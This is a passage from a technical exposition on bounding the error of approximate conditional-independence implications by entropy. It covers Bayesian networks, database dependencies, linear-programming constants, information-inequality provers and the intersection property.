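(X₁;X₂), (X₁;X₃|X₂), …, (X₁;Xₙ|X₂…Xₙ₋₁),

and the conclusion is (X₁;X₂…Xₙ). By the chain rule its error is exactly the sum of the premise errors.

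Small errors can therefore add up to a large one, as in the example of the 201 readings of a coin. If every variable except the first has a local error of e, a network of n variables has a diagram error of (n − 1)e.

Adding arrows to the graph is an easy way to reduce the diagram error, but it leaves fewer d-separations to read off. A new arrow moves a variable from the "other predecessors" to the parents in one premise, and by weak union this can't increase that premise's error. If every pair of variables has an arrow between them, the diagram error is zero for every distribution, but the graph has no d-separations.

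The theorem also has no counterpart for dependence. If C fails to d-separate A from B, some distribution that fits the network violates (A;B|C), but a particular one may not. For example, let B be a pair of independent coins, A a copy of the first and C a copy of the second. This distribution fits the chain A → B → C with a diagram error of zero. B shares a full bit with each of A and C, and the trail from A to C is open when nothing is conditioned on, yet A and C are independent. If an argument relies on two variables being dependent, that dependence has to be measured or separately assumed.

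The theorem also does not carry over to undirected graphs, where the rules for reading off independencies rely on the intersection property. If the graph was learned from data, the errors of the statements in its recursive basis are also estimates.

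## Constants known for database dependencies and for marginal independencies

d-separation guarantees a constant of 1, but only when the premises are the recursive basis of a Bayesian network. Kenig and Suciu, and later Kenig alone, also found constants for two kinds of premise that need no graph. These are the dependencies that database designers look for in tables, and independence statements that condition on nothing.

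### Functional and multivalued dependencies

Suppose a college records who teaches each course and which books the course uses.

| Course | Teacher | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Ames | Red |
| Algebra | Ames | Blue |
| Algebra | Bose | Red |
| Algebra | Bose | Blue |
| Logic | Cole | Green |

A functional dependency X → Y holds in a table if any two rows that agree on the columns X also agree on the columns Y. In this table, Teacher → Course holds because each teacher has only one course, but Course → Teacher fails because algebra has two teachers.

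A multivalued dependency X ↠ Y | Z involves all the columns of the table. It holds if, whenever two rows agree on X, the table also contains the row that combines the Y values of one with the Z values of the other. Course ↠ Teacher | Book holds in the college's table, since both algebra teachers appear with both algebra books. The college could therefore split the table into one of courses and teachers and one of courses and books, and joining these on the course would give back exactly the original five rows. If Bose stopped using the blue book and the college deleted that row, the dependency would fail, and the join would still produce the deleted row. Database researchers call such a row spurious.

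Lee showed in 1987 how to translate these dependencies into statements about entropy. Pick a row at random, with every row equally likely. Then

- X → Y holds in the table exactly when H(Y|X) = 0, and
- X ↠ Y | Z holds in the table exactly when (Y;Z|X) holds, or in other words when I(Y;Z|X) = 0.

The functional case is immediate because both sides mean that the X value determines the Y value. In the multivalued case, the dependency means that the rows with any given X value contain every combination of their Y values with their Z values. Each combination occurs exactly once because a row consists only of X, Y and Z, so all combinations are equally likely and Y and Z are independent given X. Conversely, if Y and Z are independent given X, every such combination has positive probability and so must be in the table.

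A conditional independence statement that mentions every variable, as (Y;Z|X) does here, is called saturated. Under Lee's translation, a violated dependency also has an error, measured in bits. After the college deletes the row for Bose and the blue book, the mutual information between teacher and book in the three remaining algebra rows is 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 ≈ 0.252 bits. Algebra accounts for three of the four rows, so the error of (Teacher;Book|Course) is three quarters of this, or 0.189 bits.

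### Embedded dependencies

The translation fails for an embedded multivalued dependency, which is defined like a multivalued dependency but leaves out some of the columns. Kenig and Suciu show this with a five-row table.

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| a | c | e |
| b | c | e |
| a | d | e |
| b | d | e |
| b | d | f |

If we ignore X₃, every combination of X₁ and X₂ occurs, so the embedded multivalued dependency between them with an empty left-hand side holds. But X₁ and X₂ are not independent, because the combination of b and d occurs twice, once with e and once with f. The probability that X₁ is a is therefore 2/5 overall and 1/2 when X₂ is c, and the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ is 0.020 bits.

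The argument for the multivalued case relied on each combination of values occurring only once, which is no longer true when we drop a column. One direction still holds, because independent columns must still contain every combination of their values. The bounds below cover functional and multivalued dependencies but not embedded ones.

### Testing an implication on two rows

Before looking for a constant, we need to know that the exact implication is valid. If every premise is a saturated statement or a functional dependency, it is enough to check the implication on tables with two rows, each of probability 1/2. The conclusion can be any conditional independence statement or functional dependency.

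The error of a statement on a two-row table depends only on which columns the rows agree on. A statement (A;B|C) has an error of 1 bit if the rows agree on all of C but differ somewhere in A and somewhere in B, and 0 otherwise. A → B fails only if the rows agree on A and differ somewhere in B. An implication is valid if no two-row table satisfies all the premises and violates the conclusion. With n columns there are 2ⁿ − 1 cases to check, but we can skip those where the conclusion holds.

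For a valid example, take the premises Course ↠ Teacher | Book and Teacher → Book, and the conclusion Course → Book. Intuitively, if all the teachers of a course use all its books, and each teacher uses only one book, then the course has only one book. To violate the conclusion, two rows must agree on the course and differ on the book. That leaves two cases:

- If the teachers differ, the rows violate Course ↠ Teacher | Book.
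- If the teachers agree, the rows violate Teacher → Book.

So no two-row table is a counterexample, and the implication is valid.

The premise Course ↠ Teacher | Book does not imply the conclusion (Teacher;Book), which means that teacher and book are independent overall. Two rows that differ on course, teacher and book form a counterexample. They violate the conclusion because they differ on both teacher and book, but they satisfy the premise because it only constrains rows that agree on the course. The algebra row for Ames and the red book, together with the logic row, is such a pair.

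Sagiv and colleagues proved in 1981 that this test works for dependencies in tables. Kenig and Suciu showed that it also works for probability distributions, and even for all polymatroids. So an implication among saturated statements and functional dependencies is valid for distributions exactly when it is valid for tables. *Conditional independence on semiring relations* (2023) extends this equivalence to tables whose rows carry other kinds of value, such as counts. The same complete set of rules applies whenever the values come from a semiring (a system with addition and multiplication) in which non-zero values never add or multiply to zero and common non-zero factors cancel.

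The test isn't reliable for other premises. For example, it wrongly accepts the implication from (X;Y) and (X;Z) to (X;YZ). Two rows that differ on both X and YZ must differ on Y or on Z, so they violate a premise. But the three-bit parity example satisfies both premises and violates the conclusion.

### The known constants

Every valid implication from saturated statements and functional dependencies has an error bound, and so does every valid implication from marginal statements. In the table below, the conclusion (A;B|C) can have any form unless a restriction is listed.

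| Premises | Conclusion | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated statements and functional dependencies | A functional dependency | 1 |
| Saturated statements and functional dependencies | (A;B\|C) | The number of variables in the smaller of A and B |
| Saturated statements, pairwise disjoint | (A;B\|C), saturated | 1 |
| Marginal statements | (A;B\|C) | The number of variables in the smaller of A and B |

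Kenig and Suciu proved the two bounds with constant 1. For general conclusions from saturated premises, their constant was |A| × |B|, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of variables in A and B. This is at most n²/4 for n variables. In 2023, Kenig reduced this constant to the smaller of |A| and |B|, which is at most n/2, and made the same improvement for marginal premises. For a functional dependency with several columns on its right-hand side, Kenig's formula would give the number of those columns, so the older constant of 1 is still better.

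The bound for functional dependencies is useful for mined constraints. Suppose we mine forty functional dependencies, each with an error of 0.001 bits, from a table of 10,000 distinct rows. Any functional dependency that follows from them has an error of at most 0.04 bits, however long its proof. Kenig and Suciu also show that a key, meaning a set of columns that determines all the others, becomes exact if we delete at most a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of the rows, where c is its error in bits. So if the forty dependencies imply that X is a key, we need to delete at most 273 of the 10,000 rows to make it exact.

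Two saturated statements are disjoint, in Kenig and Suciu's sense, if one side of either statement lies entirely within the condition of the other. For example, in a table with columns A, B, C, D and E, the premises (A;BDE|C) and (B;DE|AC) are disjoint, because A is part of the condition AC. They imply (AB;DE|C). If their errors are 0.01 and 0.02 bits, the premise error is 0.03. The bounds on the conclusion's error are then

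- 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 bits from Kenig and Suciu's general constant,
- 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 bits from Kenig's constant, and
- 0.03 bits from the constant for disjoint premises.

The proof for disjoint premises uses the I-measure. The premises' regions don't overlap, so together they cover the conclusion's region without counting any part of it twice. The rest of each premise's region is a sum of conditional mutual informations, so it can't be negative.

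### Why elementary conclusions have constant 1

All the bounds for saturated premises, except the one for disjoint premises, rely on an induction. Its simplest case is a conclusion (x;y|Z) where x and y are single variables, which Kenig and Suciu call elemental. They assume only that the implication passes the two-row test and prove an error bound for every polymatroid, so passing the test is enough for the implication to hold.

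We can assume that all the premises are saturated. A functional dependency X → Y can be replaced by two saturated statements without changing the premise error, since

H(Y|X) = I(Y;W|X) + H(Y|XW),

where W stands for the remaining columns. The proof then goes as follows.

1. Take two rows that agree on Z and on nothing else. They violate the conclusion, so they must violate some premise (A;B|C). This means that C lies inside Z, while A and B each contain a variable outside Z. Since x and y aren't in Z, each of them is in A or in B.
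2. If x and y are on opposite sides of the premise, decomposition and weak union give I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(A;B|C), and the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise x and y are on the same side, say A. Choose a variable u in B that is outside Z. By the chain rule, I(x;y|Z) ≤ I(x;u|Z) + I(x;y|uZ).
4. Split the premise's error into I(A;uV|C) + I(A;B′|CuV), where V is the part of B inside Z and B′ is the rest of B without u. The first term is at least I(x;u|Z), so it pays for the first term in step 3. The second term is the error of another saturated statement, which replaces the premise.
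5. The original premises imply (x;y|uZ), because (A;B|C) gives (x;u|yZ), and contraction and weak union do the rest. The new list of premises also implies it. The term we removed has no error on any pair of rows that agree on u and Z, so it can't have been needed to rule out a counterexample. We can therefore go back to step 1 with u added to the condition.

Every round adds a variable to the condition, so the process ends, at the latest when x and y are the only variables outside it. No part of a premise's error pays for more than one term, so the constant is 1. With the premises (XY;U) and (X;Y|U) and the conclusion (X;Y), for example, one round gives

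I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;U) + I(X;Y|U) ≤ I(XY;U) + I(X;Y|U).

The chain rule splits a general conclusion (A;B|C) into |A| × |B| elemental ones, each with constant 1, which gives Kenig and Suciu's constant of |A| × |B|. Kenig extended the induction to conclusions with a single variable on one side and a group on the other. Only the smaller group then needs to be split, so the constant is its size.

When a functional dependency has several columns on the right, Kenig and Suciu split each premise's error between the columns, so that each share counts toward the bound for only one column. The argument for general conclusions instead counts the full premise error for each part of A, even though the parts may depend on different portions of it. Kenig and Suciu left open whether the constant 1 holds for all conclusions from saturated premises, and Kenig's smaller constant doesn't settle the question.

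### Marginal premises

The constant is also 1 for marginal premises if one side of the conclusion is a single variable. In the earlier example with two coins and two observers, the premises were (X;Y) and (XY;WV) and the conclusion was (X;YWV). Both premises are marginal and X is a single variable, so the constant is 1 and the error is at most 0.0308 bits. We can get this bound without counting leaves or looking for a better grouping of the errors.

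Kenig also proves that we can delete any variable that doesn't appear in the conclusion from marginal premises. If we only want to conclude (X;YW) in the same example, we can replace (XY;WV) with (XY;W). This lowers the premise's error from 0.0204 to 0.0103 bits and the bound from 0.0308 to 0.0207 bits.

The two-row test doesn't work for marginal premises, but another of Kenig's lemmas quickly rules out some invalid implications. An implication can hold only if at least one premise mentions all the variables in the conclusion and has at least one of them on each side. The lemma applies to all premises and conclusions, marginal or not, whose groups don't overlap. If no premise meets the condition, let the conclusion's variables be fair bits that are independent except that their sum is even, and let all other variables be independent fair bits. Every premise then holds, but the conclusion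 has an error of 1 bit. For example, (X;Y) and (X;Z) don't imply (X;YZ), because neither premise mentions all three variables.

### Splitting real tables approximately

Database designers can use several multivalued dependencies to split a table into an acyclic schema, a set of smaller tables linked in a tree, where the tables that contain any given column form a connected part of the tree. A single missing row can invalidate an exact split. Kenig, Mundra and colleagues (2019), in *Mining Approximate Acyclic Schemes from Relations*, therefore built Maimon, a system that searches tables for approximate dependencies and combines them into approximate schemas.

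The quantity J, which goes back to Lee, measures the error of a schema that splits a table into smaller ones. J is the sum of the entropies of the smaller tables, minus the entropies of the columns shared by each linked pair, minus the entropy of the whole row. It is zero exactly when joining the smaller tables gives back the original. For a split into two tables, J is the conditional mutual information of the corresponding multivalued dependency.

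A schema with m tables corresponds to m − 1 multivalued dependencies, one for each link in the tree. Kenig and colleagues prove that J is at least the largest of the dependencies' errors and at most their sum. If each of three dependencies has an error of at most 0.05 bits, the resulting four-table schema has a J of at most 0.15 bits. The system can therefore search for dependencies one at a time and still bound the error of the schema it builds from them.

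Approximation makes the search harder because the same X can have several finest splits. In the exact case there is only one, because if X ↠ AB | C and X ↠ AC | B both hold, then A, B and C are mutually independent given X. Suppose instead that the threshold is 1 bit, A, B and C are copies of one fair bit, and X is constant. Separating any one of the three from the other two gives an error of 1 bit, but separating all three gives an error of 2 bits. Maimon would have to output three different splits, none finer than the others.

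Kenig and colleagues tested Maimon on 20 real datasets. Finding the exact multivalued dependencies in a table of 777,676 rows and 12 columns took about an hour. Runs on five datasets, including the two widest, with 42 and 45 columns, exceeded the five-hour limit.

They looked most closely at a nine-column table of 12,960 applications to nursery schools, which has no exact split. Allowing J to rise to 0.5 bits produced 415 schemas. One of them, with a J of 0.277, splits the table into four smaller ones that take up 95.7 per cent less space, but joining them adds 26.8 per cent spurious rows. Several others save more than 80 per cent of the space with fewer than 10 per cent spurious rows. The savings are unusually large because the table contains every combination of its first eight columns and so is very repetitive.

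*Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies* (2022) proves that a schema with s spurious rows for every original row satisfies

J ≤ log₂(1 + s).

For a split into two tables, this follows because the conditional mutual information is the smallest KL divergence to any distribution in which the independence holds. The multivalued dependency holds exactly in the join of the two tables, so by Lee's result the uniform distribution on the join's rows satisfies the independence. The divergence from the original distribution to this one is the logarithm of the ratio of their row counts, log₂(1 + s). A J of 0.277 therefore implies at least 21 per cent spurious rows, not far below the 26.8 per cent in the nursery data.

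There is no bound in the other direction. Suppose 100 teachers each use all of 100 books, and another 100 teachers each use one book that nobody else uses. The table has 10,100 rows, and the mutual information between teacher and book is only 0.146 bits. But if we store the teachers and the books in separate lists and then combine them, we get 200 × 200 = 40,000 rows, almost three spurious rows for every real one. As we replace 100 with larger numbers, the mutual information goes to zero while the ratio of spurious to real rows approaches three. *Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies* therefore bounds the number of spurious rows from above for tables whose rows are chosen at random.

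Kenig and colleagues nevertheless found J a fairly good guide in practice, as schemas with a higher J consistently had more spurious rows across their datasets. The largest J that kept spurious rows below 20 per cent ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 bits, depending on the dataset. The 0.3 must be approximate, since the inequality above rules out anything over 0.263 bits.

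## Computing the best constant by linear programming

The theorems so far cover only a few kinds of premises. When the premises are of different kinds, such as a functional dependency and some marginal statements, a computer can use linear programming to find the best constant that the Shannon inequalities allow, as long as there aren't too many variables. Linear programming maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities.

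### Setting up the program

The unknowns are the 2ⁿ − 1 joint entropies of the non-empty groups of n variables. The error of any statement is a weighted sum of these entropies.

The constraints are the Shannon inequalities. We only need a short list of them, the elemental inequalities:

- H(X | all the other variables) ≥ 0, for each variable X;
- I(X;Y|S) ≥ 0, for each pair of variables X and Y and each set S of other variables, including the empty set.

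Every other Shannon inequality is a sum of elemental inequalities, by the chain rule. There are n + n(n − 1)/2 × 2ⁿ⁻² of them, which is 9 for three variables, 28 for four and 85 for five.

We add the constraint that the premise error is at most 1 and maximise the conclusion's error. The limit of 1 only sets the scale, because multiplying all the entropies of a polymatroid by the same positive number gives another polymatroid with the same ratio between the two errors. The maximum is therefore the largest possible ratio, which is the best constant for polymatroids. It is also valid for distributions, since their entropies form polymatroids, though a smaller constant may work for them.

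With ten variables, the linear program has 1,023 unknowns and 11,530 elemental inequalities. With twenty, it has over a million unknowns and about 50 million inequalities. We can make it smaller without changing the answer by merging variables that always appear together in the premises and the conclusion. In the earlier example with two coins and two observers, this reduces four variables to three.

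### A three-variable example

Suppose Z determines both X and Y, but each is independent of Z. Then X must be constant, because Z determines it but carries no information about it, and the same goes for Y. The premises are Z → XY, (X;Z) and (Y;Z), and the conclusion is that XY is constant, so its error is H(XY). The theorems for saturated premises don't apply because (X;Z) leaves out Y, and the theorem for marginal premises doesn't apply because Z → XY conditions on Z.

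In terms of entropies, the premise error is

H(XY|Z) + I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z) = H(XYZ) + H(X) + H(Y) + H(Z) − H(XZ) − H(YZ).

The program maximises H(XY) over seven unknowns, subject to nine elemental inequalities and the limit on the premise error. The maximum is 2. The entropies of the three-bit parity example, in which Z determines neither X nor Y, are one optimal solution.

So the constant is at least 2. To show that it is no larger, we use the solution of the dual program, which assigns a multiplier to each constraint. The multiplier of the limit on the premise error is 2, the constant itself. The others are in the last column of this table.

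| Elemental quantity | Value in the parity example | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| H(X\|YZ) | 0 | 1 |
| H(Y\|XZ) | 0 | 1 |
| H(Z\|XY) | 0 | 0 |
| I(X;Y) | 0 | 1 |
| I(X;Z) | 0 | 1 |
| I(Y;Z) | 0 | 1 |
| I(X;Y\|Z) | 1 | 0 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) | 1 | 0 |
| I(Y;Z\|X) | 1 | 0 |

The multipliers are a proof, because they give the identity

2 × premise error − H(XY) = H(X|YZ) + H(Y|XZ) + I(X;Y) + I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z).

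We can check the identity by hand, since both sides expand to 2H(XYZ) + 2H(X) + 2H(Y) + 2H(Z) − 2H(XZ) − 2H(YZ) − H(XY). The right-hand side is never negative, so H(XY) is at most twice the premise error for every polymatroid. This proof doesn't depend on the solver being correct. Such multipliers exist whenever the maximum is finite.

The identity also gives a sharper bound. I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) appear on both sides, and cancelling them leaves

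H(XY) ≤ 2H(XY|Z) + I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z).

If the three errors are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.03 bits, the conclusion's error is at most 0.08 bits, whereas the constant alone gives a bound of 0.14 bits. When the errors are known, we can get the tighter bound directly by limiting each error separately in the program instead of limiting their sum.

### Software

*User Manual CAI version-1.0* (2019) traces the method to Raymond Yeung, whose program ITIP (Information Theoretic Inequality Prover) runs in MATLAB. *Proving Information Inequalities by Gaussian Elimination* (2024) lists ITIP and four successors:

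- Xitip, which uses a solver written in C;
- oXitip, a web version of Xitip;
- psitip, a Python library that also handles statements about whether a suitable extra variable exists;
- AITIP, a cloud service that writes out a proof or, if there is none, gives hints for building a smallest counterexample.

A prover like ITIP checks whether a particular inequality follows from the Shannon inequalities, so we have to propose the constant ourselves. It also accepts constraints. *An Automated Theorem Proving Framework for Information-Theoretic Results* (2021) describes its task as proving that one set of linear inequalities between entropies follows from another. We should therefore first set all the premise errors to zero and test whether the conclusion's error must also be zero. If this test fails, no constant will work. If it succeeds, some constant will, so a later failure with constant 1 only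 means that we need a larger one. With a general-purpose solver, we can maximise the conclusion's error directly instead of guessing constants.

Solvers usually return decimals, which we have to turn into exact fractions before the multipliers count as a proof. *Extracting analytic proofs from numerically solved Shannon-type Inequalities* (2017) deals with this step. *Proving Information Inequalities and Identities with Symbolic Computation* (2022) avoids the numerical program by simplifying the inequalities algebraically. The 2024 work does this by Gaussian elimination, although its heuristic method can miss a proof.

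### When there is no maximum

If the maximum is infinite, some polymatroid satisfies all the premises exactly and violates the conclusion. Most solvers can return such a polymatroid. The implication may be false, or it may hold for all distributions but not be provable from the Shannon inequalities.

For the premises (X;Y) and (X;Z) and the conclusion (X;YZ), a solver could again return the parity entropies. An actual distribution has these entropies, so the implication is false.

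Now take the premises (X;Y|U), (X;Y|V), (U;V), (U;X|Y) and (U;Y|X), with the conclusion (X;Y). The maximum is again infinite. One polymatroid behind this gives every single variable an entropy of 2, the pair UV 4, every other pair 3, and every larger group 4. All the premises have error zero, but I(X;Y) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. No distribution has these entropies, though, because every distribution satisfies

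I(X;Y) ≤ 2I(X;Y|U) + I(X;Y|V) + I(U;V) + I(U;X|Y) + I(U;Y|X).

This inequality does not follow from the Shannon inequalities, but it is a special case of one quoted by Kaced and Romashchenko (2012) in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*. The implication is therefore true for distributions, with a constant of at most 2.

After a failed run, we should first look for a small distribution that satisfies the premises and violates the conclusion, which need not have the entropies that the solver returned. If we find none, we can add known non-Shannon inequalities to the constraints and run the program again. If the maximum is now finite, the implication holds for distributions with that maximum as the constant. If it is still infinite, we don't know whether the implication holds, and it could even hold without any finite constant.

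### Why a valid implication for polymatroids has a finite constant

Suppose an exact implication holds for all polymatroids. Polymatroids are the solutions of finitely many linear inequalities, so they form a polyhedral cone, which has flat faces and finitely many edges. Every polymatroid is a sum of polymatroids on the edges, so if the conclusion's error is at most k times the premise error on every edge, the same bound holds for every polymatroid. Scaling a polymatroid doesn't change the ratio of the two errors, so each edge has just one ratio to calculate. The exact implication makes the conclusion's error zero whenever the premise error is zero, so no ratio is infinite. The best constant is therefore the largest of finitely many finite ratios. Kenig and Suciu also prove this result using cones, and note that it was already known.

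For three variables, we can find all the edges with the I-measure. Only the atom common to all three variables can be negative. If its measure is −t, each atom shared by exactly two variables must have a measure of at least t, because I(X;Y), I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) can't be negative. Subtracting t times the parity example therefore leaves no negative atoms. The remainder is a sum of nonnegative multiples of the seven two-row tables, so the cone has eight edges.

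On a two-row table every error is 0 or 1, so the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premise error is at most 1. In the parity example, the premise error is a whole number and the conclusion's error is at most 2, so the ratio is at most 2. Therefore no valid implication among three variables needs a constant above 2, and the earlier example needs exactly 2.

The argument fails for the entropies of actual distributions. With four or more variables, the cone they generate isn't polyhedral, as Kaced and Romashchenko explain, citing a theorem by Matúš.

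### How large the constant can be

Kenig and Suciu at first conjectured that a constant of 1 always suffices for polymatroids. They gave up the idea when they came across an inequality from Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2009), in *Linear rank inequalities on five or more variables*. Suppose A and B each determine Z, A and B are independent given C and also given D, C and D are independent given E, and A is independent of E. Then Z is constant, and

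H(Z) ≤ 3H(Z|A) + 2H(Z|B) + I(A;E) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D).

Dougherty and colleagues gave the inequality with 5 in place of both 3 and 2. Kenig and Suciu found the smaller coefficients and checked with ITIP that neither can be reduced.

The proof relies on one lemma, which says that if R nearly determines Z, we can replace R by Z at a cost of H(Z|R):

I(Z;S|T) ≤ I(R;S|T) + H(Z|R).

Applying it seven times gives

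1. H(Z|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B),
2. H(Z|D) ≤ I(A;B|D) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B),
3. H(Z|E) ≤ I(C;D|E) + H(Z|C) + H(Z|D),
4. I(Z;E) ≤ I(A;E) + H(Z|A).

Since H(Z) = H(Z|E) + I(Z;E), adding the last two lines and substituting the first two gives the inequality.

Reducing the 3 while leaving the other coefficients alone is a stricter test than we need, since a constant multiplies all the premises equally. A constant of 2 would double the other coefficients as well, which might make up for the smaller one. But a polymatroid rules this out. Let B be a copy of Z, and give the other groups these entropies:

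- A has 4, Z, C and D have 3 each, and E has 2;
- AE has 6, AZ, AC, AD and CD have 5, and the other pairs have 4;
- ZCD, ZCE and ZDE have 5, and all other groups of three or more have 6.

The only premise with a positive error is that A determines Z, and its error is 5 − 4 = 1. The conclusion's error is 3, so the best constant for polymatroids is exactly 3. No distribution has these entropies, because they violate the non-Shannon inequality above. With A, Z, C and D in place of X, Y, U and V, I(A;Z) is 2 and the right-hand side is 1. The best constant for distributions could therefore be lower than 3.

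A chain of one-time pads needs much larger constants, even for actual distributions. A one-time pad encrypts a string of bits by flipping some of them according to a random key of the same length. Let Y₀ be a fair bit. At step k, encrypt everything so far, Y₀…Yₖ₋₁, with a new key Zₖ, and call the result Yₖ. The premises are

- Y₀ is constant;
- for each k, Zₖ and Y₀…Yₖ₋₁ together determine Yₖ;
- for each k, (Yₖ;Zₖ).

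Together they imply that all the Y's are constant. If Y₀ is constant, then Z₁ alone determines Y₁. Since Y₁ is also independent of Z₁, it must be constant, and the same argument applies to each later Y in turn.

In the actual distribution, only the first premise fails, with an error of 1 bit. But each step doubles the total length of the Y's, so after k steps their joint entropy is 2ᵏ bits. The constant is therefore at least 2ᵏ for 2k + 1 variables. It is no larger, because H(Yₖ) is at most H(Y₀…Yₖ₋₁) plus the errors of the two premises for step k. The constant is 4 for five variables and 1,024 for twenty-one.

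Kenig and Suciu use the dual program to derive an upper bound of (2ⁿ)! on the constant for n variables. The multipliers solve a system of linear equations, so by Cramer's rule each is a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is a non-zero integer. The determinant in the numerator has fewer than 2ⁿ rows, with entries of 0, 1 and −1, so it can't exceed (2ⁿ)!.

We can tighten this bound with Hadamard's inequality, which says that a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns. In the formula for the constant, each column of the upper determinant holds the coefficients of one information quantity. An information quantity involves at most four entropies, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1, so the column's length is at most 2. There are 2ⁿ − 1 columns, so the constant is at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ − 1. For four variables this is 32,768, compared with about 20 trillion from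 the factorial bound.

Kenig and Suciu thought it unlikely that either 3 or (2ⁿ)! was the true limit, and they left the question open. Kenig still gave (2ⁿ)! as the general bound in 2023. Even with the improvements above, the upper bound grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, while the worst constant is only known to grow at least exponentially.

### Growth with the number of variables

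The table gives the known limits on the constant for n variables. In the rows for particular kinds of premises, the best constant for a given implication may be lower.

| Premises and conclusion | Constant for n variables | n = 5 | n = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive basis of a Bayesian network, any d-separation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturated statements and functional dependencies, concluding a functional dependency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
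| Saturated statements and functional dependencies, any other conclusion | At most n/2 | 2 | 5 |
| Marginal statements, any conclusion | At most n/2 | 2 | 5 |
| Any implication valid for all polymatroids | Worst case between 2^((n−1)/2), for odd n, and 2^(2ⁿ−1) | 4 to about 2 billion | 32 to 2^2047 |
| Any implication valid for distributions but not for all polymatroids | May not exist | – | – |

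The bound also grows with the number of premises. With eleven variables and forty marginal premises, each with an error of 0.001 bits, the bound on the conclusion is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 bits. A recursive basis has at most n − 1 statements, but other lists of premises can be far longer. If we limit each premise's error separately in the linear program, any premise with a multiplier of zero contributes nothing to the bound, and we can drop it.

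## Proofs that use the intersection property

The intersection property has the premises (A;B|C) and (A;C|B) and the conclusion (A;BC). That is, if B gives no information about A once C is known, and C gives none once B is known, then B and C together give no information about A. All three statements may also condition on another group of variables. The property holds for every strictly positive distribution, but no constant bounds its error, even for these distributions. Any bound must also depend on the probability of the rarest combination of B and C.

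### When B and C carry the same information

Let A, B and C be three copies of one fair coin toss. B and C each determine A, so the premises I(A;B|C) = 0 and I(A;C|B) = 0 both hold with error zero, but I(A;BC) is 1 bit. This two-row table makes the maximum in the previous section's linear program infinite.

The premises only make each of B and C redundant given the other. A temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit both help to predict ice cream sales, but neither helps once the other is known. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, notes that the property fails whenever a non-constant A is a function of B and also a function of C. With three binary variables, it can fail only if B and C are always equal or always opposite.

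The I-measure locates the problem. For every distribution,

I(A;BC) = I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B) + [I(A;B) − I(A;B|C)].

The bracket is the measure of the atom common to all three variables, which neither premise covers. Since it also equals I(B;C) − I(B;C|A), it can't exceed I(B;C), and therefore

I(A;BC) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B) + I(B;C).

If we can also show that B and C are nearly independent, we can use the intersection property with constant 1. In most proofs that need the property, though, B and C depend on each other, so we have to look at which pairs of values they can take.

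### Why positive probabilities help

Suppose that both premises hold exactly and that the values b and c can occur together. The first premise gives p(a|b,c) = p(a|c) and the second gives p(a|b,c) = p(a|b), so

p(a|b) = p(a|c).

If every pair (b,c) has positive probability, this equation links every value of B to every value of C. All these conditional distributions are then the same, so A is independent of B and C together.

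The argument puts no condition on the probabilities of A, and not every pair of values of B and C has to be possible. The values of B and C are the vertices of a graph, with an edge between b and c if they can occur together. The conditional distribution of A is the same at both ends of every edge, so it is the same throughout any connected part of the graph. If the whole graph is connected, the conclusion follows. If B and C have ten values each, 19 possible pairs out of 100 can be enough.

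If the graph isn't connected, the property fails when A is the label of the connected component that contains b and c. For other choices of A the conclusion may still be true, as in Boege's example of two identical coins B and C and an unrelated coin A.

Fink (2009), in *The binomial ideal of the intersection axiom for conditional probabilities*, described all the discrete distributions that satisfy both premises, proving a conjecture by Cartwright and Engström. Each distribution belongs to at least one family, and there is one family for each way of arranging the possible pairs (b,c) in rectangular blocks that share no value of B or C. Within a block, A has the same conditional distribution for every possible pair. There are three families if B and C have two values each, and 25 if they have three. The conclusion holds for every distribution in the single-block family, but fails for almost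 all distributions in the others.

*On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014) proves a similar result for continuous variables. If the joint density of B and C is continuous, the property holds for every A exactly when lines parallel to the axes can link all the separate pieces of the region of the plane where that density is positive.

Peters also constructed a case where this condition fails. B is uniform on the two intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. C is B plus noise of at most 0.3, so it always has the same sign as B. A is 10 if C is positive and 0 if it is negative, plus noise of at most 0.3. A depends on B and C only through their shared sign, which either one determines, so both premises hold and the conclusion fails. The distribution fits both causal graphs B → C → A and A ← B → C. Peters knew of no method that could tell from observational data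 which graph is correct.

### The double Markov property

Even when the graph of possible pairs is disconnected, the premises greatly restrict how A can depend on B and C. Suppose a city has several districts on each bank of a river and nobody crosses the river to work. Let B be the district where a person lives, C the district where she works, and A the newspaper she reads. Neither B nor C determines the other. If both premises hold, and commuters link all the districts on each bank, the choice of newspaper can depend only on the bank.

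In general, let J be the label of the connected part of the graph that contains b and c. J is a function of B and also a function of C, and it is called their common part. The argument about edges shows that A has the same conditional distribution throughout each part, so

(A;B|C) and (A;C|B) together imply (A;BC|J).

This is the double Markov property, which information theorists usually cite from an exercise in a textbook by Csiszár and Körner. Hayashi and Zhao (2026), in *Double Markovity for quantum systems*, give a short proof that groups the values of B by the conditional distribution of A, and extend the property to quantum states. They describe its use in proofs that a normal distribution is the best solution to some problem. Such proofs often establish two premises of this form but need full independence. According to the forum post *two classical answers to what do two variables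 share*, a natural latent with no redundancy error satisfies the same two premises, with the latent as A.

Since J is a function of B and C, the double Markov property also gives I(A;BC) = I(A;J) ≤ H(J). So when the premises hold exactly, the intersection property can fail by at most H(J), the entropy of the common part.

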